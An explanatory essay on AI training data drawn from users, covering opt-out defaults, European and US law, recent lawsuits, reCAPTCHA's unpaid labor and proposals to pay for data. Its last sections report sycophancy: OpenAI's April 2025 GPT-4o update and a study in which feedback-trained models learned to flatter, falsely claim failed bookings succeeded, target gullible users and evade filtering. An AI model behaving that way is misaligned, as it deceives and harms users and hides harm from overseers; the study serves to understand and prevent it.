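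The best argument for the default is that using only volunteers' chats would lower label quality by underrepresenting the kinds of people who rarely volunteer. Suppose that 30% of a chatbot's users write in languages other than English. If 2% of them volunteer, compared with 10% of English speakers, they make up only about 8% of the volunteers. A model trained on the volunteers' chats would serve them worse. Microsoft makes a version of this argument, saying that more varied conversations help Copilot with regional languages and cultural references.

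A developer could partly correct this by counting each of those volunteers' chats five times, which would restore the 30% share. This weighting works only for traits the company records, such as language, so it can't correct for cautious or unhappy people being more likely to stay out. It would also give a small number of volunteers a large influence, just as correcting for position bias does for a few clicks on a low search result.

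Still, volunteers can supply useful data, as they did for WildChat and the editing sessions GitHub recorded. A company could also ask every user once, with neither answer selected in advance. More people would probably agree than would look for a setting to switch on, and those who agreed would know they had. There are strong reasons to collect varied data, but a company can do so without relying on people not noticing.

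### Legitimate interest in Europe

European law lets companies use personal data without consent on certain grounds. One is "legitimate interest", which covers processing that a business needs for a lawful purpose, unless people's rights and interests outweigh that purpose. Every developer in King and colleagues' sample that mentioned the GDPR claimed this ground. People have a right to object to such use of their data, so an opt-out setting serves as a way to object and doesn't have to meet the standard for consent.

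The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model. It set out a test in three steps:

1. The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest.
2. The training must be necessary for it, with no less intrusive way of achieving the same result.
3. The interest must outweigh the effect on the people whose data the company uses.

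The last step depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect the use, and the Board said an unconditional opt-out can shift the balance in the company's favor. It also warned that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful unless the model is truly anonymous. Under this test, surveys of user awareness matter legally for chats, because it is hard to say that users expect companies to train on their conversations if most don't know that it happens.

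In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court reached only a preliminary view, and it gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. The decision is less helpful to a company that trains on private chats, because people don't expect the public to read what they type to a chatbot.

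People often ask chatbots about their health, and the GDPR generally forbids processing health data unless the person has given explicit consent or a narrow exception applies.

A company has to inform people whatever legal ground it relies on. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies when the company collects the data, whether or not the outsiders who later receive the data could identify anyone. The case was about an EU banking authority, and applying it to OpenAI's contractors is Constantin's own reading, though it seems a natural one. Italy's regulator had earlier fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI contested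 the fine.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the Board's position into the GDPR. Its "Digital Omnibus" package would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the same balancing test and an unconditional right to object. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree to the change. It would give companies more certainty but leave users roughly where they are now, able to refuse only if they know they have the right.

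### Notice and changed terms in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California has the strongest state law. It lets residents see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, but doesn't stop companies from collecting it. American law mostly requires companies to tell the truth about what they do with data.

In *AI (and other) Companies*, a February 2024 post, FTC staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts training on customers' data and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. A staff post is guidance and doesn't bind a court. The staff objected to secrecy and backdating, not to training, which leaves companies plenty of room. GitHub gave 30 days' notice and applied its change to data from then on, and Anthropic applied its own to new and resumed chats, so neither change looks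 like what the staff described.

Illinois law goes further for biometric data, such as voiceprints. Companies must inform people and get their consent before collecting it, and face penalties of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) describes suits under this law by journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators, who allege that nine companies trained AI on their recordings. Apple replied that the plaintiffs had shown only that their recordings were online and had given no facts suggesting that Apple used them. Meta called the claim against it incorrect. Companies could give Apple's reply to many unwitting contributors, who can rarely find out what a company trained on.

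Even people who know that a company used their data can have trouble suing together. Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome Data Privacy Suit Can’t Proceed as Class Action* (2025) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to let Chrome users sue Google as a group, because they would differ in how far they had understood or consented to its data collection. Few people would pay a lawyer to sue over their own browsing history alone. A company can therefore avoid lawsuits even when many users misunderstood its practices, if others understood them.

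### The lawsuits of 2026

OpenAI has argued in court that accepting its privacy policy counts as consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) describes the company's July motion to dismiss a suit by a Californian who alleges that OpenAI disclosed her prompts to Meta and Google. The case isn't about training, but an AI company could make the same argument about training data. If judges accept it, a user who never read the policy would still have consented to whatever it adequately disclosed.

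Two ChatGPT users filed a suit in September, mainly over disclosure. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent. The suit followed Cox's report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations, sometimes in full, and rate ChatGPT's replies. Under this arrangement, paid workers label examples that users unknowingly supply.

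OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a chat, but acknowledged that some sensitive details get through. Reviewers don't see usernames, but according to Constantin they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person lives. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about human readers, and the company pointed to a help page only after he had published. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have training switched on.

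In 2025, King and colleagues found that OpenAI's policies mentioned human review and advised users not to enter information they wouldn't want others to see. This makes it hard for the plaintiffs to show that OpenAI kept the practice secret. The plaintiffs have a better argument that a line in one of at least six documents is not enough notice of something so many people would want to know.

On October 13, a mother sued OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, in a case that does not raise the question of what users understood. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports her allegation that OpenAI drew out health details, photos and other personal information and trained its models on them. OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission for anyone under 18 and bar children under 13. According to the complaint, a child needs only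 to give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue".

In California, a minor's contract is ordinarily valid until the minor cancels it. The plaintiffs rely on an exception, under which minors cannot delegate power or make contracts about personal property that they don't immediately possess or control. They argue that chat data is such property, so the terms, including the private arbitration clause, were void from the start. They also cite a state law under which a child's claim that a parent has agreed doesn't count as consent. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether a particular child read the terms, which largely removes the problem that defeated the Chrome users. The proposed class is everyone in the United States who, from November 2022 onward, clicked "Continue" while under 18 and then sent ChatGPT at least one token.

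The property claim is the difficult step, because a court would have to decide that a teenager's homework question, once typed into ChatGPT, is personal property that the teenager no longer controls. According to the complaint, this is the first time California courts have been asked to apply these laws to an AI company.

The plaintiffs want OpenAI to return its gains and give them an equity stake in the company, or the cash value of that stake, in proportion to the tokens each child supplied. They compare OpenAI to a thief who makes wine from stolen grapes and should pay the value of the wine.

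The next day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over the safety of its products. The states also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out whether users are children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company disagreed with the allegations and pointed to the protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which it released in August (Maxwell, 2026, *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data*). His reply appears to address the states' suits more than the mother's. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also decide whether OpenAI trains on the teenager's chats, but this protects only children whose parents have set it up.

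Dozens of consumers are suing Meta over allegations that it secretly stores private videos from its smart glasses and trains AI on them. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that the suit now includes bystanders whom the glasses recorded. If the allegations are true, Meta met none of the conditions for their consent. The bystanders accepted no terms, received no notice and had no setting to change, and those who didn't know they had been filmed couldn't ask Meta to delete the video.

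### When the company is sold

Data that people agree to share with one company can also end up with another. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. A bankrupt company's assets go toward paying its debts, and Character.AI's included users' chats. These can be unusually intimate, since many people treat a companion as a friend or partner.

Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running and the buyer would receive user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

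An adult user who objects has reason to delete their chats before the sale closes. After that, deletion will depend on the buyer's terms and on whether the buyer honors the request.

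## Payment: what the labor is worth and who is owed

Character.AI's users will get nothing from the sale of their chats. Whether companies owe such people anything depends partly on how much the contribution is worth. The best-known attempt to price unwitting labor concerns CAPTCHAs.

### The $6.1 billion estimate

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2025) estimate in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, which would have earned them $6.1 billion in wages. They multiplied the number of puzzles per day by the time each one takes and by an hourly wage.

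| | Distorted words, 2009–2014 | Checkboxes and photographs, the next nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles per day | 100 million | 100 million |
| Seconds per puzzle | 9.8 | 3.53 |
| Total puzzles | 183 billion | 329 billion |
| Total hours | 497 million | 322 million |
| Wages at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion |

"Dazed & Confused: A Large-Scale Real-World User Study of reCAPTCHAv2" estimates that reCAPTCHA users produced about 250 billion labels. The total counts every word puzzle as a label, plus the fifth of later sessions estimated to include photographs. At Google's prices of $35 to $129 per 1,000 labeled items, the labels would bring in $8.75–32.3 billion each time Google sold them.

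Searles and colleagues call their figures generous lower bounds, but they warn that none of them is trained in economics and that an economist would find the analysis amateurish. Their estimates of hours are more reliable than their dollar estimates.

The figure of 100 million a day comes from a 2010 reCAPTCHA help page, and the paper calls it daily users in one place and puzzles solved in another. It is plausible for 2010. Von Ahn had said in April 2009 that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million puzzles a week, or about 57 million a day, and he later credited it with 100 million words a day in the University of Arizona's *Humans Help Solve Problems Computers Can't*.

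The volume is unlikely to have stayed constant for 14 years. Von Ahn's estimates for CAPTCHAs of all kinds rose from 60 million a day in 2007 to 200 million in 2009. Between 2008 and 2023, reCAPTCHA spread from 40,000 websites to more than 13 million. But a version released in 2018 can run without showing the visitor anything. Large-scale data from Google could settle the question, but its lawyers refused the researchers' request for it.

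The estimated time per puzzle is probably too low. Searles and colleagues measured it on 3,625 people at their own university, mostly students, who took 1.85 seconds to tick the box and 10.4 seconds to solve a photo puzzle. In an earlier study, MTurk workers took 3.1–4.9 seconds for the box and 14–26 seconds for the photo puzzle. Using the MTurk times would raise the average for the later period from 3.53 seconds to 5.3–9.1 seconds and multiply the hours by 1.5 to 2.6.

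But much of that time produced no labels. By the researchers' figures, people spent about 135 million of the later hours ticking a box.

The $7.50 hourly wage is a smaller problem. The US federal minimum is $7.25, which lowers the total to $5.9 billion. Many people around the world would do this work for less. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) tracked 100 MTurk workers for a week and found a median wage of $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 after counting unpaid time such as searching for tasks. At $2.83, the 819 million hours come to $2.3 billion.

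The estimate for the labels is much weaker. Each label took more than one puzzle on average, since people solved 1.2 billion puzzles to transcribe 440 million words in reCAPTCHA's first year. At that rate, the 183 billion word puzzles would have produced about 67 billion transcribed words, worth $2.3–8.7 billion at the same prices. But customers pay those prices to label items they have chosen, and nobody knows what a buyer would have paid for transcriptions of 67 billion smudged words.

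Users' answers to reCAPTCHA's photo puzzles may have added no labels. A forum post titled *Research Findings* reproduces a statement to The Register in which Google said that the images "are all pre-labeled" and that users' answers play no role in labeling them. This conflicts with Google's 2016 description of reCAPTCHA, unless the practice changed between the two statements.

Searles and colleagues also estimate that Google may have made $888 billion from the tracking cookies (small files that identify a browser) that reCAPTCHA sets. They assume that each of the 329 billion later sessions created a new cookie worth $2.70 over its lifetime. A returning visitor usually still has the old cookie, so they count the same cookies many times. Their estimate is larger than the $491 billion they cite for worldwide spending on digital ads in 2021.

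### The extra seconds and the going rate

Websites would have used some kind of CAPTCHA anyway, so the extra time reCAPTCHA took is a fairer measure of the work people did for Google than the total hours, even if those were accurate. In the 2008 experiment, von Ahn and colleagues tested 1,000 people on each type and found that people were about half a second faster on reCAPTCHA than on an ordinary CAPTCHA, but the difference was not significant. Based on the spread of times they report, reCAPTCHA is unlikely to have taken more than about 0.17 seconds longer. Over 183 billion puzzles, an extra 0.17 seconds each would be 8.6 million hours, or about $60 million at the minimum wage.

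But this comparison favors reCAPTCHA, because the control word was secure enough by itself and the designers could have left out the second word. If the second word took half of the 9.8 seconds, people spent 249 million hours on it, worth $1.8 billion. So the extra labor was close to zero or quite large, depending on which test websites would otherwise have used.

The market for solving CAPTCHAs gives another measure of what this labor is worth. Spammers who need thousands of email accounts pay companies that have workers solve the puzzles. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought from eight such services for *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) and also signed up as workers. Customers commonly paid $2 per 1,000 puzzles and sometimes only $1. Workers got between 50 cents and $1 per 1,000, down from as much as $10 in 2007.

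Prices have changed little since then. AIMultiple's *captcha solving services* lists one service at about $2.00–2.50 per 1,000 of Google's checkbox and photo puzzles, and xpay's *CapSolver Pricing* (2026) lists another at 80 cents.

| How to price the work | Total |
|---|---|
| All 819 million hours at $7.50, as Searles and colleagues do | $6.1 billion |
| The same hours at the $7.25 federal minimum wage | $5.9 billion |
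| The same hours at MTurk workers' $2.83 | $2.3 billion |
| Only the second word, if it took half the time | $1.8 billion |
| 512 billion puzzles at the customer's price of $1–2 per 1,000 | $0.5–1.0 billion |
| 512 billion puzzles at the worker's pay of $0.50–1 per 1,000 | $0.26–0.51 billion |
| Only the time beyond an ordinary CAPTCHA, for word puzzles | $0–0.06 billion |

Someone who solved one puzzle a day for all 14 years would have spent about eight hours on them. The work is worth $59 at the minimum wage and $5–10 at the solving services' prices.

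The market price is a poor guide to fair pay. A worker who needs 10–13 seconds per puzzle and earns 50 cents to $1 per 1,000 makes 14 to 36 cents an hour. Motoyama and colleagues tracked one service's public list of its 100 best-paid workers, whose average monthly earnings fell from $106 to $47 after the service cut its bonuses. They found many workers in China, and others in India, Russia and Eastern Europe. Customers were paying for access to websites, so the price is weak evidence of what the labels were worth to Google.

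Some people who solved reCAPTCHA puzzles were therefore paid, though not by Google. When Motoyama's team worked for one of these services, 38% of the puzzles it sent them came from reCAPTCHA. People earning a tenth of a cent per puzzle from spammers were presumably also transcribing old books.

### Rojas-Lozano v. Google

In January 2015, Gabriela Rojas-Lozano of Massachusetts sued Google for damages and restitution over what she called free labor. She had been required to solve a reCAPTCHA by typing two words when she opened a Gmail account the previous August. She argued that only the first word had anything to do with security. Google used the second to transcribe books, newspapers and images, sometimes for paying customers such as the New York Times, and didn't tell the people typing it. She proposed to represent everyone in the United States who had solved a reCAPTCHA to use a Google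 service.

Google's terms of service required such cases to be heard in California under California law. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* (2016).

Under California's main consumer statute, a plaintiff who claims that a company hid a fact has to show that the fact was "material", meaning that a reasonable customer would consider it important in deciding what to do. She also has to show that she relied on the company's account and lost something as a result. Rojas-Lozano never alleged that she would have refused the puzzle, and so gone without Gmail, if she had known about the second word. She also didn't describe what she had seen on the screen. At the hearing, her lawyer admitted that he had never asked her. Corley thought it defied common sense that she would have refused,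 and did not let her amend the complaint.

Corley found no loss either, writing that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage." She saw nothing to suggest that a reasonable person would expect to be paid for the few seconds it takes to type a word. She cited a 1946 opinion in which the Supreme Court remarked that courts may disregard a few seconds or minutes of work beyond scheduled hours because "split-second absurdities are not justified". California's wage laws protect employees, and Rojas-Lozano had never been one. Rojas-Lozano had pointed to an earlier case in which Facebook users could sue over the use of their names and pictures in ads. But California law gives people a right to the commercial value of their identity, and no law gives them a similar right to the value of a word they type.

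Finally, a separate law against unfair business practices required Corley to weigh the harm to users against the benefits. The harm was a few seconds of typing. The benefits included a free email account and improvements to Google Books and Google Maps, which are also free. She concluded that the benefits were greater.

The ruling makes sense for one person and one word, but its test of materiality oddly requires less disclosure from companies that give people less choice. Under that test, a disclosure matters only if it would change what someone does, and a person who needs the account will solve the puzzle regardless of the notice.

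### Would the same reasoning cover chatbots?

Parts of that reasoning would not apply to chatbot users. Someone who chats for half an hour a day spends about 180 hours a year, far more than a split second. Chatbot users can also act on what they learn. A plaintiff could plausibly say she would have turned off the training setting, or left out her diagnosis, if she had known about the practice. This would help her show that the fact was material, although the company would answer that it had disclosed the practice in its policies.

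The balance of harm and benefit changes too. A conversation can contain things people would pay to keep private. Companies also train on data from some paying customers, including GitHub's Copilot Pro subscribers, and can't justify this to them as the price of a free account.

The law on short periods of work has also changed. Google had cited a Starbucks worker's failed claim for pay for the few minutes he spent closing the shop each day. That case was then on appeal, and in 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled in favor of the worker, who, unlike a chatbot user, was an employee.

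The first of two remaining obstacles is that users spend those 180 hours on their own questions. Rojas-Lozano could point to a second CAPTCHA word that did nothing for her, but a chatbot user would have typed the same request even if the company had never trained on it. A claim for wages is therefore weaker for a chat than for a CAPTCHA, even though the chat takes much longer.

A plaintiff must also show a loss, and a company's profit from a conversation does not count as the user's loss. The plaintiff needs a law that gives the data itself a value, which explains why the suit seeking an equity stake in OpenAI for children treats their chats as property.

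### Exploitation or an uneven bargain

Media scholars have argued since at least 2000 over whether using a website is a kind of work. Avanesi and Teurlings (2022), in *“I’m Not a Robot,” or am I?*, describe two camps. One holds that users do unpaid work that makes money for the company. The other sees users as an audience and the company as something like a landlord, charging advertisers rent for access to them. The company owes users wages if they are workers, but if it collects rent, a tax or stronger competition would make more sense than back pay.

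Avanesi and Teurlings think Google can be taking value from people in either case. They compare reCAPTCHA with the system that preceded factories, in which merchants gave raw materials to people who worked in their own homes. Google likewise sends small tasks to scattered people and uses the combined results to improve its services, which attract more users and advertising. But the merchants paid for each finished piece, while CAPTCHA solvers get only access to the page they wanted.

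Avanesi and Teurlings also argue that solving CAPTCHAs is compulsory. They compare a visitor's freedom to leave the website with a worker's freedom to turn down a job, since neither owns what they need. Tiziana Terranova's 2000 essay "Free Labor" described unpaid online work as "voluntarily given and unwaged, enjoyed and exploited". This fits the ESP Game well, but people rarely enjoy CAPTCHAs or volunteer to solve them.

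The comparison goes too far, because skipping a website doesn't usually leave someone unable to pay the rent, as turning down every job does. Still, it partly holds when a service is hard to avoid. In October 2020, 46.5% of the 10,000 most visited websites used reCAPTCHA.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, defended the ruling in *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*. He wrote that the parties to an exchange rarely gain equally, and that one side's larger gain shouldn't be grounds for a lawsuit. He noted that a suit by Yelp reviewers who wanted to count as employees had also failed.

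Goldman is right that an unequal gain isn't wrong in itself. A shopper who buys a $2 pen doesn't wrong the shop by using it to sign a million-dollar contract. This counts against the common claim that Google must owe people money because it made so much. It doesn't answer Rojas-Lozano's other complaint, that Google hadn't told her about half of the exchange, because the shop in the example knew what it was selling.

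### What one person's data adds

A more ambitious proposal would routinely pay people for their data. In a 2018 paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two colleagues objected that technology companies treat data as a by-product of consumption that the companies are entitled to collect. They wanted the law and the market to treat it as the product of users' work, with most of the benefit going to users.

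Economists have an awkward reply, which is that one person's data is worth almost nothing to a company that has everyone else's. Suppose that a chatbot company has 100 million users and gains $100 million each time the number of people whose chats it trains on grows tenfold:

value of the data = $100 million × log₁₀(number of people)

The data is then worth $800 million, or $8 per person. But how much the company would pay to keep someone depends on how much it would lose if that person left.

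| Who withholds their chats | What the company loses | Loss per person who withholds |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| Half of the users | $30 million | $0.60 |
| 90% of the users | $100 million | $1.11 |
| Everyone | $800 million | $8.00 |

If the company paid each user 43 cents, it would pay out $43 million and keep the other $757 million. These numbers are invented, but diminishing returns also occur in practice. One of Google's newer ranking models outperforms earlier ones while using a hundredth of the data.

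Data also costs almost nothing to copy, so once several companies have it, competition drives its price toward zero. The price falls further because people resemble one another. In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues argue that when others share their data, a company can infer a lot about someone who hasn't, so it has little reason to pay that person, who then has less reason to withhold their own.

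Some people's data is harder to replace than others'. A doctor who corrects a chatbot's advice about a drug dose supplies knowledge that most users don't have, and companies already pay for such work. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites reports that Mercor, which connects AI companies with experts who help train models, was on track to earn $450 million a year and was discussing a $10 billion valuation. A doctor who makes the same correction while using a chatbot at work gets only a better answer in return. If companies owe any individuals a meaningful sum, they probably owe it to people like this doctor.

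### Schemes that pay

Existing schemes mostly pay organizations or people who sign up to work. Publishers license their articles to AI companies. hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, started with a plan to sell image labels and share the revenue with the websites that showed its puzzles, although the visitors who solved them got nothing.

Projects that collect data from ordinary users tend to compensate them with free access rather than money. Arena's voters get free access to leading chatbots, as did the people who shared their conversations with WildChat. Yupp gave people credits they could exchange for cash when they compared chatbots' answers. It closed in March 2026, though not necessarily because of the payments.

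Unions have won better terms for some professionals. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points to the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, under which studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. These agreements show that people can bargain over the use of their voices, faces and writing as well as their hours. But writers and actors can bargain with their employers and strike, which a person solving a CAPTCHA can't do.

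### Bargaining as a group

Users would need an organization to negotiate for them. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that people pool their data with a trusted intermediary, which would bargain with AI companies over pay, limits on how the companies use the data, and reports on what they did with it. The proposal is mainly for journalists, researchers and artists, but it also covers the records that chatbots keep of their users.

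Data producers who bargain as a group face a legal risk in the United States, because sellers who agree on terms together can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare that these groups don't break antitrust law. They also want better methods for estimating how much a set of data improves a model, so that a group can tell whether an offer is fair. They acknowledge in a footnote that a group could itself become too powerful.

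Even if half of the invented chatbot company's users joined a union and withheld their chats, the company could train on everybody else's and would lose only $30 million, so it would have no reason to offer them more than 60 cents each. A union of all chatbot users would therefore need nearly everyone to join, but a few thousand nurses or speakers of a rarely recorded language might be hard to replace. This is another reason to start with existing groups in fields such as medicine and journalism, as Vincent and colleagues recommend.

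They also expect people to provide better data when they have a stake in the results. But in paid labeling, higher pay has often brought more work without improving its quality, and paid survey-takers have used chatbots to write their answers. A company that paid for each conversation would soon receive many needless ones, some written by software. An intermediary could avoid this by bargaining for terms that don't reward volume, such as a lower subscription price for everyone or a ban on particular uses of the data.

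## What models learn from user approval

Users' ratings can change how a chatbot treats everyone who uses it. A wrong image label usually does limited harm. A model trained on streetcars labeled as buses will call streetcars buses, but it will still recognize dogs, and anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. Ratings can have wider effects when developers use them for alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. The ratings then define good behavior, and training makes whatever scores highest more common. If people give high ratings to flattery about their poems, a model may learn to flatter them about their business plans too.

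Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

### How a 60% approval rate becomes a habit

Suppose people tell a chatbot that they plan to treat a cold with leftover antibiotics. A flattering answer praises the plan, while an honest one explains that antibiotics don't work on cold viruses. Suppose also that 60% of ratings for the flattering answer are thumbs-up, compared with 40% for the honest one, and the rest are thumbs-down. If a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the flattering answer averages +0.2 and the honest answer −0.2.

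A model that flatters with probability p then earns an average reward of

0.2p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.2,

which is highest when p is 1. A model trained to predict ratings would learn that 60% of people like the flattering answer. A chatbot trained to earn high ratings does best by flattering all of them, including the 40% who dislike it.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior. With the standard penalty, the best possible result for the model is

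new odds of flattering = old odds × e^(reward gap / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The gap here is 0.4. The table shows what happens to a model that flattered 10% of the time before training.

| β | Odds of flattering multiply by | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

The users are the same in every row, but how much the model flatters them depends heavily on how hard the developer trains it.

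Collecting more ratings makes the problem worse because the error is systematic. With ten ratings of each answer, the honest one would get more thumbs-up about 13% of the time by luck. With 100 ratings of each, the chance falls below 1%, and the developer becomes more certain that the wrong answer is better.

During training, the reward model also scores answers that no one has rated. If rated answers that agreed with the user tended to get more approval, the model being trained can score higher by agreeing more warmly than any answer a user has seen.

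### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow its published rules for model behavior, and are liked by users. It chooses how much each signal counts. The April update combined several changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary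 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal favors the honest answer by 0.1 and the thumbs signal favors the flattering one by 0.4. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

0.1(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.1 − 0.5w.

At a weight of 15%, the honest answer scores 0.025 higher than the other answer, and at 25% it scores 0.025 lower. These numbers are invented, but a modest change in weights can reverse which answer training favors.

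OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. Its account includes no comparison with a version that kept the other changes but left out the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It is also unclear how new the ratings were, because *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter post from April 29, had described them as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. OpenAI may have used them differently before, but it didn't explain.

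OpenAI tested the update in three main ways before releasing it:

- **Automated tests** of abilities and behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided releases measured sycophancy.
- **Expert testers** tried the model by hand. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery.
- **A/B tests**, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions, suggested that people liked it.

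OpenAI released the update because users reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. A flattering model can do well on all three, so the tests largely measured the same user approval that had helped train the model.

The problem was clear after two days of early use. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

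The company then promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. In its first post, it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### OpenAI's practice since then

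According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the scores as part of the reward in training. On OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users after the August 2025 release, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. This is good evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy by training against it, although OpenAI did the measuring and its definition may leave out some kinds.

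OpenAI continued to learn from users with GPT-5, which included a router that chooses which model answers each question. OpenAI trained the router continuously on when people switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness.

Less is known about 2026. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only "diverse datasets" that the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. The equivalent section for GPT-5 listed information from users as a source. OpenAI can still train on conversations that people rate, but it has not made public how much the ratings count in the reward.

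### Training a model on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on little besides user approval to isolate its effect. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the method that learns from single ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model. They used about 128,000 starting conversations in four settings.

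| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with advice on how to carry it out |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | No mention of the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | Advice that led to a choice the user enjoyed at first | To leave out the risks |
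| Discussing politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Nobody had told the model to lie. Its answers varied slightly at random, and training kept those that earned better ratings. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

In these tests every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. This is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, where many people value hard truths, so Williams and colleagues reran the tests of those conversations with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and give everyone else sound advice, even when its input did not directly describe the users as gullible.

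Training can teach a model to target gullible users because it reinforces any rule that raises the average rating. Suppose that ordinary users rate sound advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, and that the gullible 2% do the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.96, while a model that gives harmful encouragement only to the gullible users averages 1.

| Rule | Average rating |
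|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 |
| Encouragement only for the gullible 2% | 1.00 |

A company watching average satisfaction would see it rise slightly. If it read a random sample of conversations, it would be unlikely to notice the people who were harmed.

The researchers tried to prevent this in two ways. They mixed in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in several settings, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, it stopped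 falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered people away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. That is harder to detect than a lie about a ticket, which the traveler will discover.

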